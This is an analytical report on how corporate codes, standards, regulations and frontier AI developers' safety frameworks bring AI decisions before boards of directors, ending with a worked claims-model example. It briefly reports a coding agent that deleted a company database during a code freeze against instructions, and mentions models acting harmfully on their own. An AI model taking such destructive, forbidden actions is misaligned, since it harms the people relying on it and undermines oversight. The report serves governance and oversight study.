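Many countries use the G20/OECD Principles as a model for their own codes. Under the Principles, a very large AI project would go to the board as a matter of strategy or capital spending. But the Principles are written for governments, so a shareholder can't accuse a company of breaching them and has to look at the national code instead.

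The UK Corporate Governance Code covers companies in London's main listing category, including foreign ones, and listed closed-ended investment funds. Companies apply its broad Principles and may depart from its more detailed Provisions, but the law requires them to identify each year any Provision they did not follow and explain why. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the code, sets out how this works with Britain's listing rules in its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024). In a sample of 100 companies, 39 departed from at least one Provision, up from 25 a year earlier, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

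Provision 29 is the part most relevant to AI. It already called for a yearly review of the company's risk management and internal controls. For financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, the board should also declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance-sheet date. The board should describe any that were not and say what the company is doing about them. The first declarations will appear in 2027.

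A control is a check meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a rule that no lending model goes live without independent tests. Each board decides which of its controls are material. The FRC suggests that material controls could include those over "new technologies (e.g. artificial intelligence)", but does not require this. Most companies seem to have settled on 30 to 50 material controls, according to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*. With so few for a whole bank, checks on a lending model could easily be left out.

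A bank could truthfully declare all its material controls effective when none of them concerned AI, and an outsider would not be able to tell. Companies don't have to list their material controls, say how they tested them, or get outside assurance. In most cases the FRC expects the whole report on Provision 29 to be no more than two pages. The company's auditor reads the board's statement and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or the audit findings. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) explains that the auditor does not have to test the controls.

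The declaration also covers only the balance-sheet date. Suppose a bank's balance sheet is dated December 31, and in March its head of lending launches a model without the risk committee approval that the bank's rules require. The bank discovers this in June, and by September it has changed its systems so that nobody can launch a model without a record of the committee's vote. The FRC does not expect companies to report a failure they have fixed by the balance-sheet date, but if the problem became public during the year, for example in a newspaper, it expects the annual report to deal with it. A clean declaration is therefore no evidence that management respected the board's authority all year.

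Directors should be told more than the annual report needs to disclose. Under the FRC's guidance, management should report a significant issue to the board even after fixing it. The bank's board papers should therefore cover the March launch, even though its annual report could omit it. The guidance also recommends a formal schedule of reserved matters and agreed triggers for raising serious concerns with senior management and the board. It suggests that directors ask whether the company and its suppliers are using emerging technologies such as AI. None of this is mandatory, and the FRC warns against treating it as a checklist.

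The declaration may still be useful to an investigator because it is a dated statement by the whole board, and directors have to ask about controls before they can make it. If internal records later show that the AI approval process was not working at year end, the investigator can ask what the directors relied on.

In the FRC's sample of 100 British companies, 95 mentioned AI, up from 86 the year before, and 68 considered it within their risk frameworks. The risk-framework figure is more informative, since a mention of AI might be only a sentence about market trends. But even a company with AI in its risk framework may never have brought a particular system to its directors. The FRC also found that companies too often reported what their boards had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

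### King V and other codes that name AI

South Africa's King V gives directors more explicit duties over AI. It came out on October 31, 2025 and replaced King IV for financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *King V report corporate governance for South Africa*. Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025) notes that King IV referred to the "dawn of a Fourth Industrial Revolution" but did not discuss machine learning in detail.

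The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) makes the board, which it calls the "governing body", accountable for how the organization acquires, develops, uses and distributes technology. The board should approve policies on these matters and oversee how management carries them out. For AI, it should see that someone is clearly accountable for a system's decisions and outcomes, and that people can oversee and override the system to a degree that matches the risk. The board may delegate this work to its risk committee, but directors remain accountable for it.

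At a bank that replaces 300 loan officers with a model and keeps a few to hear appeals, the last of these duties matters most. Directors following King V would need to know whether so few people could realistically overrule a system that decides thousands of applications. They would not have to vote on the model, so management could launch it under a policy the board had approved, and the directors could learn about its safeguards from a later report.

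King V works on an "apply and explain" basis. An organization that claims to follow the code must apply its broad principles, explain any recommended practice it changed or left out, and publish a disclosure in a set form. The Johannesburg Stock Exchange has long required listed companies to report on their use of the King codes. But the duties over AI are recommended practices, which the Institute of Directors in South Africa says organizations should not treat as rules.

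South African courts could still use King V to judge what a careful director would have done. In *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026), Elani Vogel of the consultancy Loxton Forensics reads the code alongside the country's Companies Act, which requires directors to act with care, skill and diligence. She mainly discusses directors who use AI to make their own decisions, but she also cites a 1980 judgment that is relevant to misleading board papers. Under that judgment, a director may rely on information from others but must give it due consideration and exercise his own judgment. On that view, a vague paper about an AI "support tool" would not excuse directors who never asked what the tool supported.

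Other recent codes go less far. Vietnam's 2026 code adds AI to the emerging risks that companies must monitor closely, VnEconomy (2026) reports. The code is comply-or-explain, with annual reporting, according to Lao Dong's *Corporate Governance Principles lay the foundation*. Japan also revised its code in 2026. The Financial Services Agency's *Overview of 2026 revisions of Corporate Governance Code* (2026) stresses the board's responsibility for risks from cyberattacks, supply chains and technology leaks, and does not mention AI. It also emphasizes that boards should keep reviewing whether the company is allocating its resources well. That would give a Japanese board reason to discuss an expensive AI program, but the board might overlook a dangerous model that costs little.

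German companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which oversees it and corresponds to the board of directors elsewhere. In a discussion paper, the Government Commission on the German Corporate Governance Code says that AI "is not solely a task for the management board" and concerns the supervisory board as well. The paper is not binding, and the commission has shown little wish to turn the idea into a recommendation. Its draft of a new code, published for comment in August 2026, contained no new recommendations, according to *German Corporate Governance Code 2026* (2026).

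Investors also issue expectations. AICD's *ACSI releases updated Governance Guidelines* reports that the Australian Council of Superannuation Investors, a body for pension investors, addressed AI in its January 2026 guidelines for listed companies. A company that disregards these guidelines does not breach any code, but it may lose votes at its next shareholder meeting.

### What a management standard shows about the board

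The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish two standards that companies often cite when they describe their AI governance. One of them, ISO/IEC 38507, is for directors. It explains what the use of AI means for a governing body, which remains accountable when software makes decisions that employees used to make. The governing body should therefore check that its existing policies, limits and lines of reporting still work. Companies cannot be certified against the standard because it contains guidance, not requirements. An outsider would have to look for evidence of its use in a company's policies or board papers.

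ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify that the company meets these requirements. A certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter audits in between.

The standard assigns leadership duties to "top management", the people who direct and control the organization at the highest level. In a public company, these are usually the chief executive and other officers. They must review the management system at planned intervals, but outside directors need not take part. A company can therefore be certified even if its board knows almost nothing about its AI.

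A certificate is good evidence that the company had an organized system for managing AI, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit. If the bank's certificate covers only the division that runs its customer-service chatbot, it has no bearing on the lending model. Even if the lending model is in scope, the certificate does not show that the model is accurate or fair, because auditors examine how the company manages its models and do not approve each one.

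An investigator can still use a certificate as a lead. If it covers the lending model, the company should have a risk assessment, an assessment of the model's impact on people and a record of management's reviews. She can ask for those documents and check whether anyone sent them to the board. If the company can't produce them, there is a problem with both its certificate and its governance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organization documents who is responsible for AI risk and how they communicate, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and makes executive leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk. An appendix lists boards of directors and management among those responsible for governance, but the framework does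 not reserve any decision for directors.

NIST does not certify companies, so a company may say it "aligns with" the NIST AI Risk Management Framework after anything from a single workshop to years of work. The inventory of AI systems that the framework calls for is the easiest part to test. If a lending model was missing from the inventory, the people who report to the board on AI may not have known that the model existed.

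### Rules for banks and insurers

Financial regulators have gone further than most in describing what directors should do about models. In the United States, federal guidance used to call for a bank's board or its delegates to approve model risk policies and review them every year. The guidance that replaced it in April 2026 gives the board no role.

The standard an investigator can apply therefore depends on the date of the decision. If a US bank launched a lending model in 2025, she can ask whether its directors had approved a policy on model risk, because regulators expected them to. For a model launched in November 2026, she would have to rely on the bank's own rules. Even the older guidance did not call for directors to approve individual models.

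States are the main regulators of American insurers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and by the end of 2025 about half the states had issued it, some with changes. The bulletin states that existing laws, such as those against unfair discrimination, apply to decisions made with AI. It says each insurer should have a written program for its AI systems, led by senior managers who are "accountable to the board or an appropriate committee of the board".

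That wording creates a line of responsibility from the AI program to the directors. The insurer decides how often the managers report and about which systems. During an examination, state regulators can ask to see the program, its records and its vendor contracts. Policyholders and shareholders generally cannot, so the best public sign of a failure may be an enforcement action years later.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under the draft, a financial institution's board and senior management are responsible for overseeing AI risk, including the framework for managing it. The institution keeps an inventory of its AI uses, rates each by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, and applies stronger controls to riskier uses.

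Breaking the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines is not an offense, but the Authority can consider a poor record of following them when it assesses an institution. The draft AI guidelines gave firms twelve months to adapt once the guidelines became final. Anyone judging a Singapore bank's decision should check which version, if any, applied when the bank made it.

The board of Ping An Bank, a Chinese bank listed in Shenzhen, has approved internal rules on the bank's use of AI. Compliance Week's *China's Ping An Bank adopts board-level AI rules* (2026) describes this as a first for a listed bank and says the rules follow user accountability principles required by the national financial regulator. The approval is public evidence that AI policy reached the directors. Whether individual systems will reach them depends on what the rules require for approval and reporting.

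### The EU AI Act's duties for deployers

The EU AI Act calls an organization a "deployer" if it uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act's main duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, helps decide whom to promote or dismiss, assesses individuals' creditworthiness, or prices their life and health insurance. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk.

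Under the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Some deployers, including banks that use these systems to assess individuals' creditworthiness, must first assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. Breaches of the main deployer duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

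All these duties fall on the company and none is assigned to its board, so a compliance officer could carry out every one without involving a director. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* treats directors' duties as a complement to obligations like these. That seems right, because the Act regulates what the company does with the system, while company law determines what directors owe the company when it breaks the Act.

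The Act may not cover the lending model, because its rule on credit concerns individuals. A model that assesses a limited company probably falls outside the rule, though one that assesses a self-employed plumber may fall within it. If the bank also used AI to choose which of its 300 loan officers to dismiss, the Act would much more clearly cover that system.

These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bank that launched a credit model in autumn 2026 therefore did not break the Act by failing to assign trained people to oversee it. Its directors may still have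 been unwise to let the bank sign a long contract for a system that could not meet the December 2027 rules.

The postponement also affects directors' liability in Delaware, where courts treat a warning of illegality far more seriously than a warning of business risk. After December 2027, a report to the board that no competent person is overseeing a high-risk hiring system would be a warning that the company is breaking the law. Until then, the same report describes a business risk that directors may choose to take, unless the system breaks another law, such as a ban on discrimination.

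### Which rules would have brought the decision to the board

Suppose several banks start using the same small-business lending model in November 2026. It costs each bank $2 million a year, and none has an internal rule on AI.

None of the instruments in the table would have brought the American bank's model to its directors' attention. Under NIST's framework, the bank might have listed the model in an inventory, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification might have required a risk assessment. But both are voluntary, and management could have handled both without involving the board. Unless management misled the board or some other rule applied, this is an oversight gap.

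The British bank's directors would at least have to review its controls every year. That review could come months after the launch, and they might reasonably decide that the checks on one model were not material. If the bank has permission to use its own models to calculate regulatory capital, the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects its board to have approved a policy on model risk. In that case, having no rule that covered the model would be a failure, mostly by the directors.

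In South Africa the directors should have approved a policy on technology and overseen how the bank used AI. If they did neither, the bank would have to explain why it had not followed the recommended practice. The Singapore draft would lead to a similar criticism. In both countries the board would be at fault for setting no policy, but the head of lending might not have disobeyed anyone.

Bank capital rules come closest to requiring directors to approve the model itself. If an EU bank uses a model in the ratings that it calculates its capital from, the board or a designated committee must approve all material aspects of the rating process. Britain kept this requirement after leaving the EU, and banks in other countries may face a similar one because it follows the international Basel standards. Where it applies, launching the model without that approval would bypass the board. The requirement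 predates the current wave of AI and would apply whether or not the model used AI.

Most of these instruments put a policy before the board and leave individual decisions to be made under that policy. This is sensible, since directors can't vote on every model, but it means an investigator depends on the policy's wording to tell whether the board was bypassed. Compliance is hard to check if the policy only calls for "appropriate escalation". If it requires the risk committee to approve every model that decides more than a tenth of lending, she can compare the launch date with the approval date.

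A policy also depends on someone noticing that it applies. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, in their understanding, AI agents are in use without approval inside most organizations, often without the directors' knowledge. They give no survey figures, but the problem is plausible because an employee can start using an agent without making a purchase that needs a signature. They argue that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves, and so ought to have known about harm from unapproved agents. An investigator should therefore ask what the policy said and how the company searched for unreported AI systems.

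## Board oversight at companies that build frontier AI

The rules covered so far apply mainly to companies that use AI. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It has to decide whether to train such a model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. Developers have mostly written their own rules for these decisions, and most of those rules give the board of directors little or no role.

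### Training, using and releasing a dangerous model

Developers publish these rules in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Most frameworks use "if-then" rules. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give a fictional example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. If a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of large economic damage below 1%. They argue that a developer that can't reach that level should stop development until it can.

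Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to choose the 1% figure, as American aviation regulators did when they limited catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. For now, developers choose for themselves. If a developer publishes no figure, its managers decide how much risk to accept each time they judge the safeguards good enough. There is a strong case for having the board choose the figure, because it determines how much danger the company will impose on other people, and directors can set it long before a release is due.

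A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may act harmfully on its own. The paper also cites an estimate that major model releases came roughly every 110 days. A board that waits for its next scheduled meeting could easily be too late to influence a decision.

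When a developer's framework requires a report to the board before "deployment", an investigator has to settle what that word means before she can judge whether the report was on time. Suppose the developer gives a new model to 3,000 of its engineers in April, reports to the directors in June and releases the model publicly in July. The report was on time if "deployment" means only public release, but management bypassed the board in April if it includes use by staff.

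### Which developers have public shareholders

By December 2026, most of the leading American developers were publicly traded or part of a publicly traded company. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had been listed for years. SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and began trading on November 19, in what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the largest public offering ever. OpenAI had filed confidential IPO paperwork with the SEC, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June.

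The duty of oversight probably weighs most heavily on a company like Anthropic, a Delaware corporation whose models are nearly its whole business, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. A shareholder could easily argue that the safety of those models is mission critical. At Alphabet or Amazon, a shareholder would have to make that argument about one large business among several, though a given model would pose the same danger.

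### How twelve safety frameworks treat the board

The most detailed comparison of developers' safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The 65 weighted criteria were adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject in moderate detail but left important gaps, and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

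Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, Anthropic scored 49% and the median was 20%.

One criterion was whether a board committee oversees AI risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues describe this as board-level risk committee oversight at three companies, but they also note that Anthropic had no designated risk committee, so only two of the twelve frameworks described one. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved changes to the policy and received reports on models.

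A framework can score well on board oversight and still score poorly overall. Naver's framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee, yet its overall score was 10%, the second lowest. If a company's tests are weak, its directors may be approving a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

Names can mislead too. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of its general counsel and three other managers. The group may do useful work, but its approval of a model is a decision by management. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. The study discloses this.)

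Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contained, not whether the promised procedures were any good. A company could therefore score well by making promises it ignored, or score badly despite having careful directors because its framework was vague. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results its framework had promised. The study also did not count oversight by audit committees, which may cover AI risk at listed companies under their own charters. The 10% scores are good evidence that the published release rules barely involve directors, but much weaker evidence that the directors were never told.

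The scores also describe frameworks from 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company published a separate compliance framework that December and version 3 of the policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, so an investigator should compare the version in force on the day of the decision with the one before.

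### Who decides, who is told and who can reverse the decision

In most cases, Stelling and colleagues found, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed with a model. The frameworks they examined divided authority over a release as follows:

| Company | Who decides | Who advises or is told | Board's role in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership may decide without it | The Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and require reports; the board may reverse a decision |
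| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the reports behind it | Approves changes to the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Not clearly named; the framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Government authorities, in some cases | Little or none |
| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts, where relevant | Little or none |
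| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Internal audit may review the process | Little or none |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | The head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers receive results above a critical threshold | Little or none |

None of the six frameworks required directors to approve an ordinary release in advance. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, it would not by itself have been a bypass for leadership to release a model without a vote of the Safety and Security Committee, but refusing the committee a report it had requested or misleading it about the tests would have been. Anthropic would have broken its policy if it had released a model without first sending the trust the decision and the safeguards report. At the other four companies, a bypass would be hard to establish from the framework, so an investigator would need a committee charter or an internal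 rule.

OpenAI's committee also has powers beyond those in the framework. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee could require safety measures, up to and including halting a release. The committee is part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, which separates it somewhat from the people responsible for the company's revenue.

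Boards can generally overrule management whether or not a framework says so, but they need the information in time. A company can withdraw a model the next day if it offers it only through its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), people will copy them within hours and the company cannot retrieve the copies. Directors would have to see the tests before a release of that kind, because the power to reverse the decision afterwards is almost useless.

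A decision to relax safeguards because of competitors' conduct should also reach directors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both allowed the company to consider that conduct when judging its own safeguards. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own release would add little risk. The reasoning has some merit, but a company is most likely to use such a clause when it is falling behind competitors, which is when managers most need someone to question them.

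### Anthropic's directors, founders and trust

Anthropic's arrangements are the most elaborate, and its public offering changed them. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors therefore have firmer legal ground than most for delaying a profitable model that might hurt outsiders. But outsiders can't enforce this duty, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to sue over it.

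The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. So under version 2.2 of the policy, one of the two people who decided on a release also sat on the board that received the report.

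These powers do not give the trustees a vote on whether to release a model. The trustees can replace directors who handle risk badly, but that is a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* says the company does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and that the trust's role is to make sure leaders have reason to test future models carefully. The trustees have a right to advance notice of some major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one example.

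According to the post, the board had seven seats in early October 2026, before the offering. The trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust had no majority in practice, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust's governing agreement was not public at the time, so outsiders couldn't check how shareholders might override or dissolve the trust.

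In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that they will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trust is a real check on a founder acting alone but a weak one on a decision the founders and staff both want.

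Board oversight will face a harder test when safety costs money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A board's formal powers are a poor guide to the answer. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it in November 2023, but he was back within days under pressure from staff and investors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites that episode and asks who could really say no at Anthropic.

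### What Europe's code and California's law require

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter is the closest thing to an official standard for a frontier developer's board. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

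Commitment 8 of the chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body should oversee how the company manages the risk. Executives who run research or products should own the risks they create. A different executive, with no responsibility for those activities, should support and monitor them. Somebody should also provide assurance, meaning an evidence-backed opinion on whether the whole process is adequate. Gomez and colleagues explain that the assurance findings should go to the board or an equivalent body.

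The code would therefore fill the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. It doesn't require directors to vote on each model, and the words "another suitable independent body" could cover a body like Anthropic's trust. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but this doesn't make them public, so shareholders may not be able to see who holds the oversight role.

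California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication instead. It covers developers that train models above a set amount of computing power and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its procedures, and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send a state office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public does not see them.

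SB 53 does not require companies to give the board any role, so a company could comply by publishing a framework in which the chief executive decides alone. But once a company has promised that a board committee will review each dangerous model, skipping the review may break state law as well as the company's own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that fines run up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

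That is a trivial sum for a trillion-dollar company. The law may matter more in Delaware's courts, because a warning that management is ignoring the safety framework may now be a warning of illegality and not just of business risk. Unfortunately, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a framework in which management "may consider" consulting the board is very hard to violate.

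### Internal auditors who report to the board

Directors usually get their information about a model from the people who want to release it. Internal auditors could give them a second source. These are employees, sometimes working with outside specialists, who can examine any part of the company and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Campos and colleagues note that the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, has traditionally not required one.

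Internal audit of AI safety is rare. Seven of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, did not provide for it. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that people had followed procedure. Anthropic promised that an outside party would review its compliance about once a year, but explicitly limited the review to procedure. Such a review could confirm that the board received its report on time without checking whether the report was true.

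Gomez and colleagues propose that a chief audit executive draw up a plan and the board approve it. The auditors could then test a model's capabilities and safeguards, examine the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or examine governance, including who can approve a release and who can override a safety objection.

The main objections to audits are cost, delay and a shortage of expertise, and all three are strongest for audits of the models themselves. Few people can do that work well, and the developers already employ many of them. Testing may delay a release, and the findings quickly become outdated as users discover new ways around the safeguards. Giving auditors deep access to a model also creates another way for secrets to leak.

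These objections mostly don't apply to audits of governance. Gomez and colleagues rate them low on both cost and delay, because established methods exist and decision rules change slowly. They are also the most useful kind of audit for detecting a bypass. An auditor can compare the date a model went into internal use with the date the directors heard about it, or check whether a failed test in the engineers' files appears in the board's copy of the results, without understanding how the model works. Gomez and colleagues suggest having a permanent audit chief who brings in outside specialists for the technical work and gives them only the access they need.

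Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. An audit chief whose pay and job depend on the chief executive has good reason to go easy on the chief executive, whatever the formal reporting line. To protect the auditor's independence, the board would have to control the appointment, budget and any dismissal, and meet the auditor without management present.

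## Deciding which AI decisions must reach the board

Few of the laws and codes described so far require a particular AI decision to go to the directors, so most companies have to write that rule themselves. A company first lists its AI systems, because nobody can escalate a system that isn't on the list, and rates the harm each could do. It then sets the level of harm at which a decision becomes a reserved matter, names an officer who must bring such decisions forward, and chooses whether they go to the full board or a committee.

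### Listing and rating the systems

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, has set out one of the clearer versions of the first two steps. It issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the expectations on oversight and risk systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle from October 2028.

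Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* explains that the draft guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) distinguished a model from a use case, the specific setting in which someone applies the model. An AI inventory works best if it lists use cases. A language model that summarizes job applications and also ranks the applicants should have two entries, because ranking can do far more harm.

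The draft's definition of AI left out tools that only follow predefined rules. That is reasonable for an AI regulator, but it would probably have excluded MCAS, the Boeing flight software. A company would do better to list any software that makes important decisions, whether or not it calls that software AI.

The list also has to cover vendors' tools, as Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink the AI Governance Gap* (2026) advises. Purchasing records are a start, but they will miss free tools and new AI features in software the company already owns. Staff surveys, expense claims and network logs can reveal some of the rest.

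The next step is to rate each use of AI. Corporate Board Member's *AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue* suggests sorting decisions into tiers by how reversible they are and whether they could affect someone's money, health or legal standing. Management can design the tiers, as long as the directors require them.

On launch day, companies can easily overestimate how reversible an AI decision is. *Stop Hallucinating* (Solway and Flynn, 2026) gives the illustration of a bank that buys an AI agent platform and builds hundreds of workflows on it over 12 to 18 months. When the price rises, the bank finds that leaving would mean rebuilding the workflows and retraining its staff. The reversibility rating should therefore reflect how hard the system will be to remove once it is fully in use.

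Singapore's draft called for two risk ratings, one before safeguards and one after. The rating before safeguards is the better guide to who should decide. If directors heard only about systems that still rated as high-risk after safeguards, management's confidence in its own safeguards could be enough to keep a system from them.

### Five ways to set the level

Most existing thresholds are sums of money, but companies already set them much lower where cost is a poor measure of what could go wrong. Moonpig's threshold is £12 million for capital projects but £100,000 a year for non-audit work by its external auditor, presumably because that work could compromise the auditor's independence. Future plc reserves most litigation with costs above £100,000 for its board.

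For AI, a company could use any of five measures. The triggers below are invented.

| Measure | Possible trigger | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | Possible losses above $25 million a year | Cheap systems that do serious harm, especially to outsiders who never sue |
| People affected | Decisions about more than 100,000 people a year | Severe harm to a few, such as wrong drug doses for 200 patients |
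| Legal exposure | Any use that a regulator classes as high-risk | Dangers that no law covers yet |
| Autonomy | The system can move money, change records or refuse a customer without a person's approval | Advice that employees almost always follow |
| Dependence of the core business | A failure would stop a main product for a day | Harmful systems outside the main business, such as a hiring tool |

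A monetary threshold for board review should include possible losses as well as the purchase price, or it will exclude cheap systems like the hypothetical bank's lending model.

Some companies already use legal exposure to decide what must reach the board. GBG's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2024), from a British identity-checking company, reserves initiatives likely to have a material regulatory or competition impact. But whether a law applies can depend on details that change after launch. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains that California's rules on automated decisions may not apply if a human reviewer understands the system's output, analyzes it independently and has authority to overrule it. A company might classify a hiring tool as exempt because a recruiter checks every result. If the recruiter later gets busy and approves everything, the rules may apply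 while the company still treats the tool as exempt.

An AI system's autonomy depends heavily on the access a company gives it. Solway and Flynn describe how, in July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a database during a "code freeze", despite instructions not to make changes. A rule about software that can delete live records would have flagged that agent, while a threshold based on price probably would not have.

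A decision should go to the board if it meets any of the five triggers. Combining them into a single score would be worse, because a low price could then offset a serious danger. A company that adopts only one measure should probably choose dependence, since it is closest to the idea of mission-critical risk in Delaware law.

A catch-all clause is a useful addition. The *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2026) of Mitie Group, a British facilities company, reserves any decision likely to have a material financial, operational, strategic or reputational impact. Like Moonpig's, it does not mention AI and depends on a manager judging the impact beforehand.

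### An invented example: the claims model

Suppose a health insurer wants a model to decide claims. The model will handle 2,000,000 claims a year and wrongly deny 1.5% of them, at an average of $1,200 each. That is 30,000 wrongful denials a year, totaling $36 million. The insurer's rules let management approve projects that put up to $25 million a year at risk, including customers' money, so this project has to go to the board.

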